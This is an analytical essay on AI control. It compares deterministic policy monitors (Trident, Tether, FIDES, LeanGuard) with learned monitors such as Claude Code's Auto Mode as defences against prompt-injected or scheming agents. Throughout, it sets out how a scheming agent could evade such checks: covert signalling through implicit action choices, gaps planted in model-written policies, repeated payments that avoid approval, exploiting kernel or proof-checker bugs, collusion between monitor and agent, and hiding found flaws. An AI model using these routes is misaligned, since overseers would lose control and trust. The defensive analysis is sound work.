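Fixing the plan in advance also prevents an agent from doing tasks such as "take care of what this email asks for". *Trident* lets its planner get information from untrusted text, but only in small, measured amounts. The planner can send the data-reading model a question with k permitted answers, and the monitor deducts log₂ k bits from an influence budget, β. For the caterer's email, checking whether it contains an invoice uses one bit, and checking which of three vendors sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner can't read free text, but it can pass a reference to that text to a tool.

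The planner can also learn something from whether a query or call succeeds. If hidden data could affect the outcome, the monitor deducts one bit from a feedback budget, σ. When too little budget remains to report the outcome, the monitor doesn't run the query or call.

An observable trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran. *Trident* proves that an attacker who controls only the untrusted content can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) traces, rounded down. In the paper's worked example, the budgets are β = 3 and σ = 2, so the limit is 32, but only 10 traces are possible.

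The proof counts the endings of a tree that branches at each charged reply. Suppose r bits remain and the next reply has k possible values and costs c bits. The charge is at least log₂ k, so k ≤ 2^c. If each branch has at most 2^(r−c) endings, then the total is at most:

k × 2^(r−c) ≤ 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r

Repeating this step from the ends of the tree back to its root gives 2^(β+σ).

The bound grows quickly in practice. On ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks created for *Trident*, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 19 and 5 bits allow about 16.8 million traces. The budgets were too high to run out in these tests, so the low attack rates came from hiding the text, from the policies and from user review.

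None of this limits a scheming planner's own choices. The theorem holds the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices fixed, and it treats the planner as a fixed function of what it receives. The 32 traces are this planner's responses to different outside texts. A different planner could produce 32 entirely different traces, all harmful. If both budgets are zero, an attacker can't change the trace, but the one remaining trace could still be a theft that the planner intended from the start.

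The budget limits what a scheming planner can learn from an outside accomplice. The accomplice couldn't email it detailed instructions, because the planner would never see the text. They might still manage to send a prearranged signal, since one bit is enough to tell the planner when to act.

The root policy limits the planner itself. *Trident* proves that every executed call passes this policy, no matter what the models propose. If the administrator allows payments only to vendors on file, the planner can't pay anyone else.

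The narrower policies for each task are less dependable here, partly because the same underlying model served as planner and policy writer in the experiments. The monitor also approves a call that exceeds the task's policies, without asking the user, if the call passes the root policy and all its arguments are trusted, meaning that no text from an attacker could have influenced them. The proofs appear to count values that the planner writes itself as trusted. If so, a scheming planner could enter an amount of $5,000 and pay a vendor on file repeatedly without the user being asked, unless the root policy also limited the number of payments.

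This shortcut and a fairly loose root policy are both reasonable against prompt injection. In one test, the researchers replaced their handwritten root policies with generic ones that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every write. With GPT-4.1, task completion under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and no attack succeeded when a user reviewed the requests. But those attacks all came from planted text, so a company worried about scheming should put much more work into the root policy than this result suggests.

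### What labels cannot mark

These systems label data by its source, such as a file, web page or message, and none of them treats the model's weights as a source. FIDES by default labels the first messages in a conversation trusted and public, and Tether starts the agent's working memory at the least restrictive label. Whatever the model acquired in training therefore enters without a label.

Suppose a customer's home address appeared on a web page in the model's training data. The layer labels the address Secret when the agent reads it in the customer file, but if the model reproduces it from training in a web request, the request can still be labeled Public. The clearance policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested avoids this problem for email because it compares the recipient's clearance with the agent's own, regardless of where the words came from.

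Labels don't record an agent's intentions either. Suppose two versions of the maintenance agent read the same fault report and source files, and one writes an honest repair while the other writes a repair with a back door. Both files get the same label, because a label records which data may have influenced the output.

Labels hold up better for data that the agent reads during the task. Tether and FORGE assume that a model's output may depend on everything in its context, so the model can't remove a label by paraphrasing or encrypting a secret. Methods such as *Sightline* weaken this protection by dropping the labels of inputs that seem to have had no influence on the output. A scheming model would have a reason to make a secret's influence hard to detect.

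An agent could also try to remove a label from data by saving the data in a note and reading it in a later session. *Trident* treats everything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted, so outside text stays untrusted when it is saved this way. But it does not track secrecy, so a company that wants to protect its customer file also needs secrecy labels that persist between sessions.

Implicit flows are more dangerous when the model is hostile. FIDES allows them. An honest agent would probably leak little through them, but a scheming agent could agree on a code with someone who can observe its actions. If it can choose among eight permitted actions, each choice conveys three bits, and twelve choices are enough for a ten-digit telephone number. The traditional response is to list such channels and reduce how much each can carry. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may not be enough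 as agents become more strategic.

### Treating everything the model emits as untrusted

One remedy is to label all of the model's output as untrusted from the start. In FORGE, this takes one more rule, which marks every message from the model as tainted. FORGE then refuses every external message that may carry secrets, including ordinary ones that the agent writes after reading the customer file. Dropping the Tainted condition would have the same effect.

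In FIDES, the same change would stop nearly all useful work. A consequential action requires a trusted label, which the model could no longer produce. The maintenance agent could still read files, but it couldn't deploy anything, even with a correct build and a valid approval.

The ReplanInject results give a rough idea of how this remedy would affect task completion and the number of approval requests, because most of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. Once FIDES's planner reads such text, its later consequential actions fail the policy, much as all consequential actions would under this remedy. Without approvals, FIDES completed 5.1% of the attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 3.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it could request approval from a user, who granted every request in this test, it completed 36.6% and 75.2%, with an average of 1.19 and 1.46 requests per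 run. The remedy would probably require more requests, because FIDES's planner could still act freely until it read untrusted text. It would also make the user's judgement the main protection against harmful actions.

A less demanding approach is to require a specific source for the arguments that matter most, as the payment template in *Trident* does for the vendor's account number. The monitor records which tool, record and field supplied the number, so it rejects one written by the planner even if the label is "trusted". The company's deployment rule sets the same requirement for the build's fingerprint. A rule that only excludes outside influence would let a scheming planner supply either value itself.

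If the policy layer requires payee accounts and build fingerprints to come from a trusted source, the agent can still write an email or a repair, but it can't choose the payee or substitute another build. This works because a reliable record of the right value already exists, which isn't true of code the agent has been asked to write.

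## Why a scheming model finds these checks harder to subvert than learned monitors

Instead of writing rules, the company could have a second model judge each of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a learned monitor of this kind called Auto Mode, in which a classifier built on another Claude model decides whether a risky command may run. Where people can write an exact rule, though, there are four reasons to expect that a scheming agent would find the rule harder to get around:

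1. A deterministic check reads typed facts and not the agent's prose, so there is nothing to persuade.
2. The check is not a model, so it can't share the agent's goals, collude with it or inherit its blind spots.
3. The same facts always give the same verdict, so repeated attempts gain nothing.
4. People can prove properties of the check over all sequences of actions, and once they find a flaw they can fix it at its cause.

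If all four premises hold, a deterministic layer is harder to subvert than a learned monitor, but a capable agent might still break it.

### Typed facts and persuasion

A typed fact is a value of a fixed kind, such as a tool's name, a file path or an amount in dollars. To enforce the deployment rule, the layer needs only one typed fact from the agent, the build's fingerprint. If every fingerprint has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the layer can reject anything else, so the agent can't include an argument for making an exception. A learned monitor that reads the agent's whole transcript would also read any such argument, and might accept it.

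The classifier in Anthropic's Auto Mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results that tools return. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise "talk the classifier into making a bad call". Including that material also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

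A learned monitor can therefore get much of the benefit of the first premise, but not all of it, because the command it judges is still text that the agent wrote, and it still has to interpret what the user wanted. Anthropic examined 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but misinterpreted something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. The deployment rule leaves no such room for interpretation, because each approval records one fingerprint and the rule checks whether it matches.

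*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) converted evidence about tools and their behaviour into structured facts and gave the same facts to three kinds of judge: a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three gave the right verdict in each of 20 scenarios, some of which combined harmless-looking steps into a harmful whole. With so few scenarios, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The hostile party was also the tool, not the agent. Still, the result suggests that in ordinary cases good facts matter more than the kind of judge. A deterministic check should have an advantage mainly when someone is trying to mislead the judge.

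However, other code has to produce the typed facts. A parser turns raw text or bytes into structured values, and an adapter translates a tool's own format into the facts that the rules use. Both handle input that the agent controls. If either makes a mistake, the rule evaluator will apply a correct rule to false facts.

The file compression program lean-zip shows how this can happen around verified code. Its developers proved in Lean that its compression and decompression work correctly. A tester using Claude then ran it 105 million times on varied inputs and, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), found no memory errors in the application code. The tester found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in the module that reads an archive's header, which had no theorems. As kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* explains, this module reserved as much memory as the header specified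 without checking the number. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

Developers can verify parsers too. Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, chose a Linux parser that reads descriptions of video devices. Two memory errors of the same kind in this parser became public sixteen years apart, and attackers used the second to unlock phones. The company describes rewriting the parser in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, comparing its behaviour with the original's and then proving that the new version is free of this kind of error. Verification seems to work well where people apply it. Kirancodes.me compares lean-zip with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Earlier tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

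The company can also reduce how much there is to parse by giving the agent narrower tools. A deploy tool that accepts one fingerprint needs a very simple parser, whereas a shell tool accepts programs in a complete programming language. Tether observes a shell command's effects instead of parsing its text. For a network request, it checks both the IP address and every domain name involved, so a false name can't hide the real destination. Observing effects requires much more trusted code than comparing two fingerprints, so the first premise is strongest for narrow tools.

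### Shared goals and shared blind spots

Auto Mode's classifier and the agent it judges are both Claude models. If training had given both the same hidden goal, the classifier might recognise what the agent was doing and let it continue. They would not need to communicate, since each could predict that the other had the same goal. Code that compares two fingerprints has no goals, so it can't cooperate with the agent.

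Shared blind spots can do damage even if neither model is scheming. An agent may attempt a harmful action because it doesn't recognise the harm, and a monitor with similar training may not recognise it either. The monitor could then miss a much larger share of this agent's harmful actions than of attacks from other sources. Auto Mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions Claude had attempted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send out data. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because the two sets contain different kinds of action and the first has only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Choosing a monitor from another developer may not remove the shared blind spots, because different developers' models learn from much of the same text.

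However, models increasingly write these checks. A language model proposed and revised Tether's experimental policy, and another drafted LeanGuard's rules. A scheming model could leave a gap in a policy for an agent to use later. If the same model also runs the agent, the agent may be good at guessing where the gap is.

People can inspect a written rule before the agent starts work, and the rule doesn't change when an opportunity to subvert it arises. A learned monitor makes a new judgement at each call, so nobody can review it before it takes effect. Inspection of written rules can extend to formal proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs, and proved it consistent, meaning that it will not accept contradictory results. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, closely supervised the work, and Lean's official checker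 verified the proof. If the official checker works correctly, the proof is valid whatever Claude's aims were.

People still have to inspect whatever the proofs don't cover. For example, one of Tether's proved properties is that the agent cannot change protected system files, except those the policy exempts. Suppose the company lets a model write the list of exemptions, and the model adds the file that stores user accounts. The property still holds, but the agent can now change that file. Reading the seven proved properties is less work than reading the policy's 24 rules, but a person also has to approve the lists those properties refer to.

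### The same verdict on every attempt

If a learned monitor sometimes misses a harmful call by chance, the agent can try again after a denial. If each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of getting through, which was Auto Mode's miss rate on the generated attempts to send out data, the chance of at least one success would be about 16% after three attempts and 69% after twenty. This probably overstates the risk, because 5.7% is an average over different calls, and the classifier may miss some of them every time and others never. But Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode can give different verdicts on the same recorded run, so trying again may sometimes work. Anthropic limits retries by having Claude Code stop the agent and ask a person after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

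A deterministic check that refuses a call will keep refusing it until the facts change. A frozen classifier can be just as consistent, but if the agent expresses the same action another way, the classifier receives a new input and may give a different verdict. A check on typed facts converts both versions into the same facts, if its parser or tracing works. Tether does this for file copying, which Linux allows through many commands and system calls. Determinism is therefore much more useful combined with typed facts than alone.

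Predictability can also help the agent. An agent that knows the rules can work out in advance which actions will pass, without making a refused attempt that might alert someone. Any gap it finds will work every time. A learned monitor that catches 90% of the same actions leaves the agent unsure whether it will be caught, and a scheming agent that must avoid detection might decide not to try. For harms that the rules don't cover, a learned monitor may therefore be the better deterrent. Random audits can also create some of this uncertainty.

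For harms that the rules do cover, the policy should be safe even if the agent knows it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "open design" and argued that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Sistla and colleagues assume that Tether's adversary knows the full policy. If no permitted sequence of actions sends secret data to an outside host, an agent cannot find one by reading the rules.

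The company can search the same rules for gaps before the agent does. If the language model that looks for proofs about Tether's policy can't prove a property, it can look for a counterexample, a specific sequence of permitted actions that breaks the property, which Lean also checks. Nobody can do the same for a learned monitor, because no document lists what it permits. An agent built on a similar model might still predict many of the monitor's verdicts, so the agent may be less uncertain than the company about what the monitor will allow.

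### Tether and Auto Mode on the same attacks

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software tasks in ten simulated production environments. The recordings included harmless runs, in which an agent worked only on its assigned task, and attack runs, in which it also pursued a harmful side task. They replayed the runs step by step through Tether and had Auto Mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, judge the same runs. They tested Auto Mode first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

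| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 1.7% |
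| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 4.7% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 9.7% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 3.5% |

With its default rules, Auto Mode blocked many harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest, mainly because it refused file edits that the task description had allowed. Giving it the policy reduced these false positives to below Tether's level, but it then missed more attacks. Sistla and colleagues attribute the additional misses to the model treating addresses outside the policy's list of permitted hosts inconsistently. Ordinary code can look up an address in a list without error, so a learned monitor has little to offer for this task.

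The two monitors also had different evidence. Auto Mode judged a command mainly from its text, while Tether ran the command and observed its effects. Some of Tether's advantage therefore comes from better evidence rather than deterministic rules. A learned monitor given Tether's record of these effects might have caught more attacks, but the researchers didn't test this.

Tether's advantage was much smaller on LinuxArena, where Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and had about a third as many false positives as Tether. A company worried mostly about honest mistakes might reasonably prefer that setup. But the two misses matter more against a scheming agent, because it could look for similar actions.

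The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers counted only runs in which Tether can model every action. They also had a language model propose rules, tested them on benchmark runs, and had the model revise them until the policy met its safety properties without blocking too much harmless work. The shared rules came from this process, so the 344 attacks were not a fresh test of those rules, although the researchers set each task's labels and permitted hosts without using information about the harmful side tasks. Auto Mode's default rules were not comparably tuned to these benchmarks.

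The agents in the recorded runs also couldn't react to Tether's refusals, whereas a scheming agent would. The comparison shows that one set of rules can separate these attacks from ordinary work, and that a model given the same rules applies them less reliably. It doesn't measure the miss rate on new attacks, which would require freezing the policy before testing it on attacks that weren't used to develop it.

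Some of the false positives were arguably correct refusals. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files the task hadn't requested, and 7 involved contact with hosts the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. In the remaining 17, commands such as a search through the whole disk had opened secret files, and Tether had to treat them as read by the agent. In practice, most blocked runs would still be harmless. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's rates would block that run and about 47 harmless ones.

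### Proofs and repairs

The usual way to prove that a property holds for action sequences of any length is induction, which means showing that it holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it.

Tether's policy has four secrecy levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Suppose the agent's context, T, starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can change T. Both actions replace T with T ⊔ label(r), where r is the source of the data, and the policy permits them only if label(r) ⊑ Sensitive. The join of two labels at or below Sensitive is also at or below Sensitive, so T never reaches Secret, however long the agent works and whatever it is trying to do. The full theorem also covers copies of secret data and confirms that none of that data reaches the context under a lower label.

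This proof depends on having a written condition for each permitted action. For a learned monitor, the condition would be something like "the classifier's score is below the threshold", and the classifier computes that score using billions of learned parameters. Nobody knows how to use those parameters to prove that every permitted action keeps secret data out of the agent's context.

Written conditions also make repairs more precise. Sistla and colleagues argue that developers can trace every successful attack on a deterministic system to a specific cause, while a monitor with an improved prompt may still fail on similar inputs. Their repairs to Tether cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 40% to 0%.

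Repairing a learned monitor can introduce new misses while fixing old ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

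The two tests measured different things, so 7% and 0% are not comparable. Apollo's test is also more convincing because it used a separate set. The agent that attacked Tether ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a stronger model might find bugs that it missed.

Even so, the 2% loss shows a disadvantage of learned monitors. A change that helps with one attack can affect the verdict on another in ways that only further testing reveals. In Tether, new rules can't cancel an existing denial, but that guarantee covers only the rules. Developers can still introduce errors when they repair the code that traces commands.

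### AI that finds flaws in bulk

Proofs do not cover the trusted computing base, where AI is now finding many flaws. On October 13, 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in Windows and its other software. This brought the year's total above 4,000, compared with 1,261 in 2020, the previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models for the increase. Its monthly fixes had already grown from 570 in July to 974 in September (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*).

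Linux, which Tether runs on, has similar problems. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated system that confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws and generated patches for them. Such a flaw lets a program already running on a computer gain rights it should not have, and the maintenance agent's test process is such a program. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per flaw. Tether's guarantee assumes that nobody attacks the operating system's kernel, and these numbers make that assumption harder to accept for a capable agent.

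Few of the known flaws lead to actual attacks. By mid-October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. But attackers often have easier ways in, so this figure is a poor guide to the behavior of an agent that already runs code on the machine and has no other way past the rules.

Proof checkers have had flaws too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean accepted the invalid proof because its checker had failed to examine part of a definition. A second, independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the version used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of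 Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another flaw, which let Lean display a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

Such flaws matter if a company asks an untrusted model to prove that the company's policy is safe. The model could exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a real proof, and the company would then rely on an unsafe policy. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical and has not seen an agent try such an exploit without being told to. A flaw in Lean's runtime would be more immediately dangerous to Tether, which uses that runtime to evaluate its rules while the agent works.

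Lean's developers responded by verifying the checkers. The consistency proof for one checker, con-leche, rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler and runtime could still introduce errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would then have to exploit errors in both languages' compilers or runtimes to pass both checkers. Despite the extra assurance, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library.

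In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts the value of second checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error the main checker missed, and he would prefer smaller main checkers. De Moura replies that the false disproof needed two separate bugs, so an independent checker still helps if people keep it up to date. Both favour a small core that people can examine thoroughly.

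A component's size matters because defenders and attackers can use the same tools to look for flaws, and an agent needs only one that the defender missed. Suppose a defender's search finds each exploitable flaw with probability 95%, independently of the others. If the component has two flaws, the chance of finding both is 0.95², or about 90%. If it has 100, the chance of finding all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The same search would therefore probably find every exploitable flaw in a small rule evaluator but almost certainly miss some in an operating system.

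AI is also making proofs easier for defenders to produce. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates production cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI to help prove it correct. Larger programs are still difficult to cover completely. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of Lean about CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They produced 18,898 theorems and lemmas and found 418 bugs, about 55 of which can crash the program or corrupt its memory, but the accepted work covers only 16% of the program. *Trident*'s monitor is written in Python, so its trusted computing base includes a Python interpreter of this size.

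Defenders can search for flaws with full access to the source code and repair what they find before the agent starts work, but they also have to install the repairs. Krebs reports that security teams are struggling to test such large batches of updates before deploying them. A company that takes a month to update its machines gives the agent a month to exploit flaws that are already public.

This doesn't make learned monitors safer by comparison. Auto Mode also relies on an operating system and ordinary software to carry out its decisions, so an agent that took over the machine could bypass it too. A learned monitor might recognise an attempt to exploit a flaw, which a rule about deployments would not, but only before the attempt succeeded.

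The company can depend less on the agent's machine by moving the most important checks to a second machine that accepts only tool calls. Suppose the second machine holds the deployment password, the approval records and the deployment check. An agent that exploited a Linux flaw would control its own machine, but it would still have to request deployment from the second machine, which would still compare the fingerprints. The customer file is harder to protect, because the agent's own machine has to read it. If all network traffic passes through the second machine, that machine can still block traffic to every address outside the company's list after such an exploit, but the labels that the first machine attaches to the data are no longer reliable.

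## What deterministic checks cannot catch

Even a policy layer without a single bug, on a machine that the agent cannot take over, lets some harm through. Some requirements are of a kind that no monitor can enforce by watching an agent and refusing its actions. Some actions satisfy every rule and still do harm because of what they mean. Some activity never reaches the layer, and some requirements exist only in people's heads. (A mistaken rule also lets harm through, but its owner can correct it.)

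### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Schneider introduced security automata as part of a proof about the limits of monitoring. The proof concerns any monitor that watches the steps of a single run, knows nothing about the future or about other possible runs, and can only stop the run. If such a monitor enforces a policy, three things must be true of the policy:

- It judges each run on its own, because the monitor sees only one.
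- If it rejects a partial run, it rejects every continuation too. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a bad partial run continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- If it rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of that run, because the monitor has to step in at a definite moment.

If P(r) means that the policy accepts run r, the last two conditions are:

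¬P(r) ⇒ ¬P(r followed by s), for every finite r and every s

¬P(r) ⇒ ¬P(b), for some finite beginning b of r

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The company's deployment rule is an example. Releasing an unapproved build violates the rule at a definite step, and nothing the agent does afterwards undoes the violation.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a monitor of this kind can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because any breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the breach because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. For the same reason, a policy layer can't guarantee that the company's website is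 never down for more than a minute. It can detect that the minute has passed, but refusing the agent's next tool call doesn't bring the site back.

### Requirements that something must happen

Suppose the company also wants the agent to eventually answer every fault report. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite record can prove a breach, because the agent could still answer later. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. An automaton can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

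Similarly, an agent that makes no tool calls breaks none of the company's safety rules. If a rule sets a deadline, such as answering within 24 hours, the layer can detect a breach, but it still can't make the model write the answer.

Many practical requirements mix safety and liveness. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites the result that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. One example is the requirement that approved builds, and only approved builds, go live. The layer can guarantee that no unapproved build goes live, but it can't guarantee that the agent ever deploys an approved one.

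A monitor can enforce more policies if it can change what the program does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They count a policy as enforced if the monitor's output always obeys it and any run that already obeyed it keeps its meaning. By this standard, monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program can enforce only safety properties. Edit automata can also enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness.

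Suppose the company gives its agent a tool that takes the website offline for repairs, and requires that the site always come back online. A layer that can only refuse actions may make things worse, because stopping the agent halfway leaves the site offline. A layer that can insert actions can bring the site back when the agent's session ends. Suppressing actions helps when several belong together. For example, the layer could hold back a payment until the agent has entered the matching order, then release both. This works only if the agent can enter the order without first seeing the result of the payment.

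Access control systems have a practical version of this idea. Baracaldo describes "obligations", actions that must accompany an access decision, sometimes within a set time. One component decides on the request and returns the obligation with its decision, and another enforces the decision and carries out the obligation.

However, the layer can only insert actions that ordinary code can perform, such as restarting a website or sending a standard acknowledgement. Ordinary code can't repair the invoicing software, which is why the company uses an agent. The code that performs the inserted actions also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

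### Requirements that compare runs

Edit automata still watch one run at a time, and some requirements can't be judged that way. The best known is non-interference, which requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Suppose an agent has learned from the customer file whether a certain customer is in debt, and then fetches one of two permitted documentation pages from an outside site. Two agents might behave as follows:

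| Is the customer in debt? | Agent X fetches | Agent Y fetches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Page 1 | Page 1 |
| No | Page 1 | Page 2 |

If the customer is in debt, both agents fetch page 1. Agent X would have fetched it anyway, so its request reveals nothing, but Agent Y's request reveals the debt to anyone who knows how it chooses. A monitor that sees only this run can't distinguish the two agents, because they would act differently only if the customer were not in debt.

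Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. One version of non-interference, for example, requires that for every run with secret inputs, the system also has a run with no secret inputs and the same public events.

Another of their examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs. A layer that keeps records between sessions can at least compute an average over the sessions that took place, but it cannot use those records to find out what the agent would have done with different customer data.

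Additional refusals can never break a safety property, because an agent that does less has fewer ways to do something forbidden. But they can break a hyperproperty such as non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing. An observer might see either digit whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. Removing every behaviour except printing the secret bit leaves only runs that were acceptable before, but the output now reveals the secret.

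Monitors can still protect secrets, but they also block some behaviour that leaks nothing. According to Schneider, mechanisms that claim to prevent information flow really enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. For example, the two-state machine that bans all web requests after the agent has read the customer file stops Agent X as well as Agent Y. The labelled language LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is more precise, but it still stops a program that changes something public in a branch that depends on a secret, even if the other branch would have made the same change.

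### Harm that every rule permits

The limits on monitoring matter more because some harmful acts break no rule. Suppose a maintenance agent is responding to a fault report that customers have to log in too often. It edits the file that handles log-in sessions, which it is allowed to do. The change fixes the problem but also leaves some sessions open after the customer has logged out. The company's tests pass because none of them covers that case. A person reads the change, finds it plausible and approves the build, and the agent deploys exactly that build.

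Every fact the layer checked is true. The agent was allowed to edit the file, the test system reported a pass, and the fingerprint matches the one the person approved. The flaw is an example of semantic harm, which comes from what an action means, even though every rule permits it. Sistla and colleagues give a similar example, a malicious change to code in a permitted file, and conclude that no formal runtime monitor can prevent such attacks.

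The reason follows from what makes a check deterministic. Let F(r) be the list of facts that the layer extracts from run r. If an honest repair and a flawed one produce the same facts, then:

F(honest) = F(flawed) ⇒ verdict(honest) = verdict(flawed)

The company can allow both repairs or refuse both. It could forbid every change to the log-in code, but then nobody could use the agent to resolve the complaint.

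The company could also give the layer more facts to check, such as the result of a test that logging out closes every session, or a machine-checked proof that it does. The layer could then refuse any build without the required test result or proof, and this flaw would become an ordinary violation. This is worth doing for the most important requirements, but somebody has to think of each one in advance, and a sizeable program can go wrong in far more ways than its owners will list.

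This limit has little to do with the agent's intentions. Suppose two agents write identical code and take identical actions, but one introduced a flaw by mistake and the other planted it on purpose. No monitor that sees only their actions, whether learned or deterministic, can tell the two agents apart. Protecting customers doesn't require that distinction, because the flaw is equally dangerous in both cases and a check that detects it should stop both agents.

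### Poor work and misleading advice

An agent can also do harm by working badly on purpose. Suppose the company asks it to look for security flaws in a new library, and it finds ten but reports only seven. It has read the right files and delivered a report on time, so the layer has no action to refuse. A deterministic rule can check that the report exists and has a heading for each file, but not that the agent tried hard. Even a person who later finds the missing flaws may be unable to tell whether the agent hid them or overlooked them.

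Deterministic checks can also miss harmful advice, because the harm happens when a person believes it. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks in simulated workplaces such as a clinic and a travel agency. LeanGuard's policy let the agents read records but not change them. Some attacks in the customer-service and travel settings were judged only on the text of the agent's reply. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

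The medical setting shows the contrast within a single domain. In these attacks, the harmful instruction went directly to the agent:

| Aim of the attack | Success without LeanGuard | Success with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Order excessive tests | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Order high-cost tests | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Collect unnecessary personal data | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Ignore an allergy | 57.5% | 26.4% |
| Manipulate a diagnosis | 53.0% | 25.5% |
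| Recommend an expensive drug | 61.7% | 37.0% |

The attacks in the top three rows need a tool call, and LeanGuard stopped all of them. The attacks in the bottom three rows can succeed through the reply alone. Their success rates also fell, but this is weak evidence that LeanGuard can recognise bad advice. The policy blocked even patient registration, so the agents completed almost none of the ordinary medical tasks either.

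Across all the settings, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. None involved a call that changed data, which is expected because the policy permits no changes. However, 158 succeeded without any permitted tool call. The replies included false bill amounts, invented company policies and requests for passport or card details under a pretext. All these attacks came from injected instructions, but a scheming agent could send such replies without them.

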